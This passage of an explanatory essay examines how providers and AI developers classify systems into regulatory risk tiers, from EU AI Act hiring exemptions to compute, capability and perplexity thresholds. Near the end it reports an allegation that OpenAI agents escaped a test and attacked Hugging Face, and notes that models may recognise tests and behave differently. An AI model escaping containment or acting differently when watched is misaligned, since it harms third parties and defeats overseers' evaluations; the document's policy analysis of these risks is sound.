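The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty. The final amending law kept it but deleted the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is on sale from the entry. The public will be able to see that a provider calls its hiring tool "preparatory", but not why. Under *Art. 49* of the Act, entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

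The register also leaves out providers who decide that their system has no listed use. They don't need an exemption, so they don't have to register or write this assessment. A provider that wants to avoid attention may therefore do better to describe its hiring software as general document management than to admit it is for recruitment and claim condition (d). As with unreported food ingredients, nobody will have a list of these decisions to check.

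### A ranking tool becomes a preparatory aid

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the best 20. The European Commission lists several tools like this among its hiring examples, and classes all of them as high-risk. The company could rewrite its description without changing the software:

| Old description | New description | Fact that would defeat the claim |
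|---|---|---|
| "Ranks applicants by predicted fit" | "Arranges applications by relevance" | The software still scores people against the job |
| "Recommends a shortlist" | "Prepares files for review" | Recruiters rarely open files further down the list |
| "Predicts performance" | "Matches skills to the vacancy" | The match evaluates a person's ability to do the job, which is profiling |
| "Automates screening" | "Leaves every decision to the recruiter" | The recruiter relies on the ranking when deciding |

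The third row is probably the most damaging. If the software uses personal data to judge how suitable someone is, it is profiling them, so the company can't use the exemption even if the task is preparatory.

The second row would take some data to establish. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads 40 applications. If the software's ranking had no effect on which ones the recruiter read, about 4 of those 40 would come from the software's top 40. If 36 did, the software would in effect be deciding who gets considered.

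The employer could find this out from its own records, and so could the provider if it hosts the software. The authorities could ask for the data, but they would first need a reason to look at this product. Applicants, who have the best reason to complain, might not know that the software exists. Employers normally have to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but this duty doesn't apply to an exempt system.

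Sales material is easier to check. The European Commission says a system's purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising, terms and technical documents taken together. A bare disclaimer isn't enough, it says, if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use. An official could find the contradiction in an afternoon if a company registers a "preparatory aid" while its salespeople promise "your top 20 candidates".

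The company could also change the software itself. The Commission would exempt a program that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. But it classes a tool as high-risk if the tool takes a recruiter's criteria, such as skills and years of experience, and produces a shortlist of matching people. The two can be hard to tell apart, since searching the database for "five years of Python" also produces a list of people. The lower tier is reasonable if the program shows every match in alphabetical order, because it no longer evaluates applicants, but not if it ranks them by putting the "most relevant" people first.

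The same matching software can also fall outside the high-risk tier when it is sold to a different customer. According to the Commission, a tool that ranks vacancies for a job seeker has no listed use as long as only the job seeker sees the results. The distinction is fair because a bad recommendation doesn't stop an employer from considering the job seeker.

### Penalties for misclassification

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the Act, can examine a system they suspect is in the wrong tier and order the provider to meet the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around those rules. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting it when told to. The Commission's AI Office usually supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect the company's premises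 and question its staff.

The maximum fine is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower. In 2026 the European Union extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million now faces a maximum fine of €1.8 million instead of €15 million.

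Suppose meeting the high-risk rules would cost this company €0.4 million. If the authorities catch it, it has to pay the fine and then comply anyway, so misclassifying stops paying when the chance of discovery, *p*, reaches

*p* = 0.4 / (fine + 0.4).

That is 2.6% with the old maximum fine and 18% with the new one. Lawsuits and lost customers would lower both figures, but having to show that the company meant to get around the rules would raise them. The company's written assessment could help the authorities show this, because it commits the company to a particular account of what the system does.

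### The 2026 amendments

The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures the rules depend on.

The Commission's guidance was also late. It was due on 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this delay played a key role in speeding up the amending law, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high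 risk classification 2026*. It won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The postponement gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets them launch more systems that the high-risk rules may never cover. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can go on selling others of the same type. The cut-off for listed uses has moved from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives providers 16 more months. A hiring tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the rules, and its provider would have a reason not to improve it much. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

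For AI in products, the new law narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This condition stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk tier just by calling a safety function "convenience". But the provider will still be the first to predict what a failure would do, as Boeing was.

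The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under the Act, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify where an existing product law already gives equal protection, so that providers don't need to meet both sets of requirements. Medical devices still count as high-risk only if they need an outside assessment, so the separate proposal to move some medical software down to Class I would also take that software out of the high-risk tier.

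### Honest confusion

Even an honest provider may find the tiers hard to apply. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner tested this in *Self-Service or Not* (2025) with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire with definitions and worked examples. Eleven employees used it on real projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone.

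Of the 67, 21 (31%) had trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law requires an outside assessment of the product. To answer it, they needed to know the details of about 20 other laws. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". "Safety component" has a different meaning in the law on machinery, so an engineer who knows that law well could give a wrong answer without noticing. Only half of the observed participants who answered a later survey felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves.

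The study didn't measure how often people chose the right tier. The researchers saw several misclassifications and noted that people who were unsure might carry on with a possibly wrong answer. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues (2024) focused on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act. All the participants in the newer study worked for one company, so people elsewhere might do better or worse. They worked individually, without the company's other experts, which the researchers say is close to conditions at a small business.

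Some of the mistakes were too cautious. When asked about banned practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, which can put a harmless system in the top tier. A company trying to save money wouldn't make that mistake, so the direction of errors may help distinguish confusion from strategy. Honest errors should put some systems too high and others too low, while strategic ones should nearly all be too low. The test is imperfect because honest people may also favour the convenient answer when a rule is vague. The EU register of exemptions will be of limited use for this test, since it contains only systems whose providers chose the lower tier.

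The Commission's own draft describes software for organising CVs as performing a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The software is exempt either way, but a provider that copied the example into its assessment would be describing one condition and citing another.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 business systems under draft versions of the Act. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in lower tiers, and couldn't classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The systems were not a random sample of European AI, and the final text and the draft guidelines should have settled some of the unclear cases. But if specialists with no product to sell couldn't classify 40% of the systems, authorities would have had trouble proving that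 a provider had deliberately chosen the wrong tier.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. Employers who use an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides the human's conclusion. The employer decides whether its tool meets this definition and doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes that the tool falls outside the law.

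In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants, so less than 5% of the employers had published an audit. Some of the rest may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them because their recruiters give enough weight to other factors. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that are ignoring the law.

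The New York State Comptroller, who audits city agencies, reported on the law's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The gap suggests that the city's review was not thorough, though the 17 cases were not proven violations. The city relied mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of.

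The EU draft is stricter than New York's rules. An employer in New York can avoid the law if the software's ranking is one factor among several and counts for no more than the others. Under the Commission's reading, the same ranking would be high-risk if it materially influenced who got an interview. The EU will also have a register, which New York lacks. But both systems depend on someone checking how recruiters really use the software.

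### Governments that classify their own AI

In the United States and Canada, government agencies sort their own uses of AI into risk tiers. They have no product to sell, but a higher tier still means more work for them.

Under American policy from April 2025, a federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The policy lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can exempt a particular use if it gives written reasons why the use doesn't meet the definition. The phrase "principal basis" allows the same argument as in New York, because an official can nearly always point to something else that went into the decision. Under an earlier version of the policy, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses in 2024 and labelled 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety,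 though the count alone doesn't show whether that share is right.

Canada uses a points system. A federal department that wants to automate a decision answers a questionnaire about the project's risks and safeguards, which produces a score as a percentage of the maximum. Scores up to 25% are Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and the rest Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it can take 15% off its risk score. A project that scores 58% would then drop to

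58% × 0.85 = 49.3%,

which moves it from Level III to Level II. This matters because a human must make the final decision at Level III, while at Level II the computer can make it.

The safeguards may well reduce the risk, so a department that uses the deduction isn't necessarily gaming the score. But the formula lets good documentation and consultation partly substitute for a human decision-maker, and a department just above 50% has a strong reason to find a few more points. Canada requires departments to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can read and dispute the answers, which the EU's shortened register entries won't allow.

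### The case against a broad high-risk tier

Ebers has the opposite worry, that the AI Act puts too many harmless systems in its high-risk tier. The Act fixes its categories in advance, so a system can be high-risk because of the field it is used in, even if it poses little danger. Ebers also objects that the Act doesn't weigh a system's benefits against its risks, and that its categories were chosen on little evidence. People might never hear about a tool that would have helped them, because a small company dropped it when it couldn't afford the compliance work.

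This objection is serious, and the EU has partly accepted it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the new definition of a safety component is meant to prevent over-classification. The exemption in Article 6(3) serves the same purpose for listed uses. Without it, a program that schedules job interviews could be subject to the same requirements as one that decides who gets them. But the exemption doesn't go as far as Ebers would like, since a ranking tool that has proved fairer than human recruiters is still high-risk.

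Assessing each system's risks and benefits separately would fix that, but the provider would have to do most of the assessing. German banks were in a similar position when regulators let them estimate their own borrowers' risk, and their estimates were lower when that reduced the capital they had to hold. A fixed list of uses is cruder, but an official can check a product against it without first deciding how dangerous the product is.

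The EU can also correct the list without a new law. The Commission must review the listed uses every year, and under certain conditions it can add or remove uses or change the four exemptions. To do this well, it needs to know how often exempt systems harm people and how often high-risk ones are harmless. The duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, so the Commission will hear much less about the exempt ones.

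## Frontier AI models: compute and capability thresholds

The same AI model can suggest recipes, sort job applications and look for weaknesses in a bank's computers, so regulators can't easily assign it to a risk tier based on its use. For the most capable models, known as frontier models, lawmakers have set compute thresholds, based on how much calculation went into training. Developers have also set capability thresholds, based on what a model can do, and they largely decide for themselves when a model has reached one.

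### The lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 1,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

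The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the notice that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the model stays in the systemic-risk tier, the developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the tier, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

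A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which applied until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations.

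### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler regard compute as the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since only well-funded developers can afford such large training runs.

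Compute is also harder to game than most of the criteria in the earlier cases. A developer that shortens its training run to stay below a threshold usually gets a weaker model, whereas sawing the crown off a fairground ride to reduce its height leaves the drop unchanged. As long as training methods stay the same, a model that is moved into a lower tier this way also poses less risk.

But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold only to make developers notify the regulator and examine their models. Tests of what each model can do would then help determine which safeguards it needs.

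### What counts towards the total

A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training, called pre-training, is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. That takes 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations, about 14% below the European line. The developer then improves the model with further training. Some of the 12 trillion tokens were also synthetic data, text that another model had written, and writing a token takes about two operations per parameter of the model that writes it.

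| What the developer counts | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Running total (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Later training, at 5% of pre-training | 0.43 | 9.07 |
| Writing 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model | 1.20 | 10.27 |

The AI Act's recital 111, a passage explaining the law's intent, includes all three rows, which puts this model above the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the first, which leaves it below. They argue that later training usually adds about 1% to the total, with 14% the largest case they knew of, and that developers repeat it too often to keep remeasuring. But they also report that such training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a compute count is least informative about the steps that add the most ability per operation. The 1% figure is probably out of date,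 because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

Heim and Koessler also think the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the 19% difference between the first and last totals in the table is only about six weeks of growth. This reasoning works for a developer that is scaling up quickly, but not for one that wants to stay just below the threshold.

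Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can make a much bigger difference. For example, suppose a 300-billion-parameter model, itself trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the total is still below the European threshold. Including the large model's training would raise it to 3.7 × 10²⁵. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from one above the bill's own threshold if they cost more than $5 million to train.

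The total can also depend on which firm does the work. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the second firm a provider's duties for the modified model if it adds more than a third of the original compute. It has added less than a quarter, so on that test alone, neither firm is responsible for the full 1.1 × 10²⁵. California's law, by contrast, adds the compute of a developer's later modifications to that of the original training run.

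### Drift in both directions

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer whose largest run uses 10²⁴ operations reaches 10²⁵ in about 20 months and 10²⁶ about 20 months later. Chips also get cheaper, so smaller firms reach the threshold too. A threshold that once covered a handful of exceptional models may eventually cover dozens of ordinary ones, which is a reason to raise it.

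Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and will fall below the European threshold in the third year.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If regulators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. The same threshold can't also single out the most advanced models, because that would require raising it.

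The research group Epoch AI uses an index of model capabilities to study these efficiency gains. It compares the leading models' scores on the index with the compute used to train them, then estimates how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

More direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes later training, and a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. In early 2025 Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would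 be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes.

McCandlish concluded that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss highly capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than most of its rivals, and so expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them. This makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that cover more of their own products. But Anthropic and its competitors keep most of their data private, so outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic trains more efficiently.

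A training total also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. Some models can solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before they answer, with no increase in training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pre-training would come under strain as companies turned to these models.

### Chips designed to an export limit

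A company may redesign a product to fall below a technical threshold that would keep it out of a large market, as Nvidia did in response to American export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that had high processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with its newer H100, cutting the speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to make the H800.

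The slower connection made the chips less useful for very large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the risk fell, but not by much. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and used careful programming to make up for the slower connection. By the rule of thumb above, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed as a criterion. The revised rule instead used total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The A800 scored

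312 × 16 = 4,992,

just above the new main limit of 4,800. A lower limit of 2,400 applied to chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was much weaker than the H100 for training, but it could read its own memory faster, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

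Nvidia did this openly and legally, so it was gaming only to the extent that the risk fell less than the tier did. Each time, the company reduced performance on the rule's criterion and kept as much as it could elsewhere. The 2023 revision worked better because processing power is closer to what makes a chip valuable for training, so cutting it made the chips less useful to Nvidia's customers than the earlier cuts had.

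### Developers' own capability thresholds

A capability threshold still covers models that become more efficient, because it applies however little compute a model needed. Caputo, Campos and colleagues note in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that how much risk to accept is a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each, it sets a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The framework applies to public products and to significant AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

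The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover similar dangers and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs. The company runs early warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a level, and internal governance bodies review the response. Large-scale internal use can trigger a review if a model reaches the levels for AI research.

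The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company now also publishes regular risk reports on its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and a review before internal deployment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

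Internal use matters because developers often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them, if they release them at all, and an unreleased model can also do harm. California's attorney general alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

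Developers do most of the testing themselves, and outsiders usually work on the developer's terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also relied partly on the company's answers to a checklist (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

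These arrangements are better than no outside check, and METR has published criticism under them. But the developer decides how much the evaluator sees, much as the cladding makers chose which samples to use in fire tests.

### How a model could end up below its threshold

Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests set only a lower bound on ability. A model that fails a task might have passed with better instructions or tools, or with more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure, but a user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A developer that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities, through haste or by design, will therefore tend to place it in too low a risk tier.

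Tests can also become too easy to be informative. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It relied instead on background trends and a little information from Anthropic, which suggested that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had also stopped distinguishing between strong models, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

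A threshold can be too narrow even if the tests are good. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's August report left cyberattacks out of its core threats, apparently because the company thought they were not catastrophic enough on their own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyberattacks, so the same model could reach a cyber threshold at one company when another company has no such threshold.

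If a developer waits until a model is ready for release to test it, staff may already have used it untested for months. Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before pre-training and continuing after release. The forecast can be based on compute and corrected using later test results.

Finally, a developer can rewrite a threshold. The August report lists changes to Anthropic's thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be legitimate, because the first versions were rough. But when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting the threshold or gaming it. It would help if the company reported for a while where each model stood under both the old and the new wording.

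A correct tier also gives little protection if its safeguards don't work. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### How developers have used their thresholds

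Developers have sometimes chosen the higher tier without proof that a model belonged there. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but had not established that it had. That July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

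Under this approach, a company needs proof to keep a model in the lower tier, so weak tests count against it, whereas they would help it if proof were needed to move the model up. The extra safeguards have a drawback for companies, because filters for dangerous biology also block some legitimate questions.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to judge whether a threshold has been met. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI doing the research must be a plausible cause.

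METR (2026) had already found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise survey of staff. The August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

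METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

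The estimate depends on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check much of the case.

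Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it.

Nothing here shows that Anthropic altered an estimate to stay in the lower tier, and Anthropic itself gave METR the figures that METR used against it. But the public report gave readers less reason for doubt than the private one did. With such wide uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. If the true figure is exactly 2, even an unbiased estimate will fall below it about half the time, so a company that waits for its best estimate to reach 2 will often act too late. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's policy reduce this problem because they let the company act on a forecast.

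### The proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A lower value means better prediction (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

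OpenAI reports its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. In natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and to cross each one only after their ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared standards and said the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

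Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a threshold measure. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, its model's perplexity may fall while the compute used stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would register the gain. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute".

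Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, one of which is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures that show how much this matters. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of capability.

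| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game, since changes to the training set-up or test format can affect it. A developer near a limit would want its loss to look higher than it is, and could, for instance, leave some computer code out of pre-training and teach it to the model later. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so an outsider can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny could deter gaming, and raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators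 inside the companies.

The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Companies would then hold back on the measured quantity and improve other things, much as Nvidia did in response to the export rules.

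Loss reflects gains in pre-training efficiency that a compute count misses, while a full compute count includes reinforcement learning, which loss misses. A regulator that used both would be harder to fool than one that relied on either, though both measures could still miss a model whose developer made reinforcement learning itself much more efficient. Kaplan would therefore also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's data, and its figures for the research speedup still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
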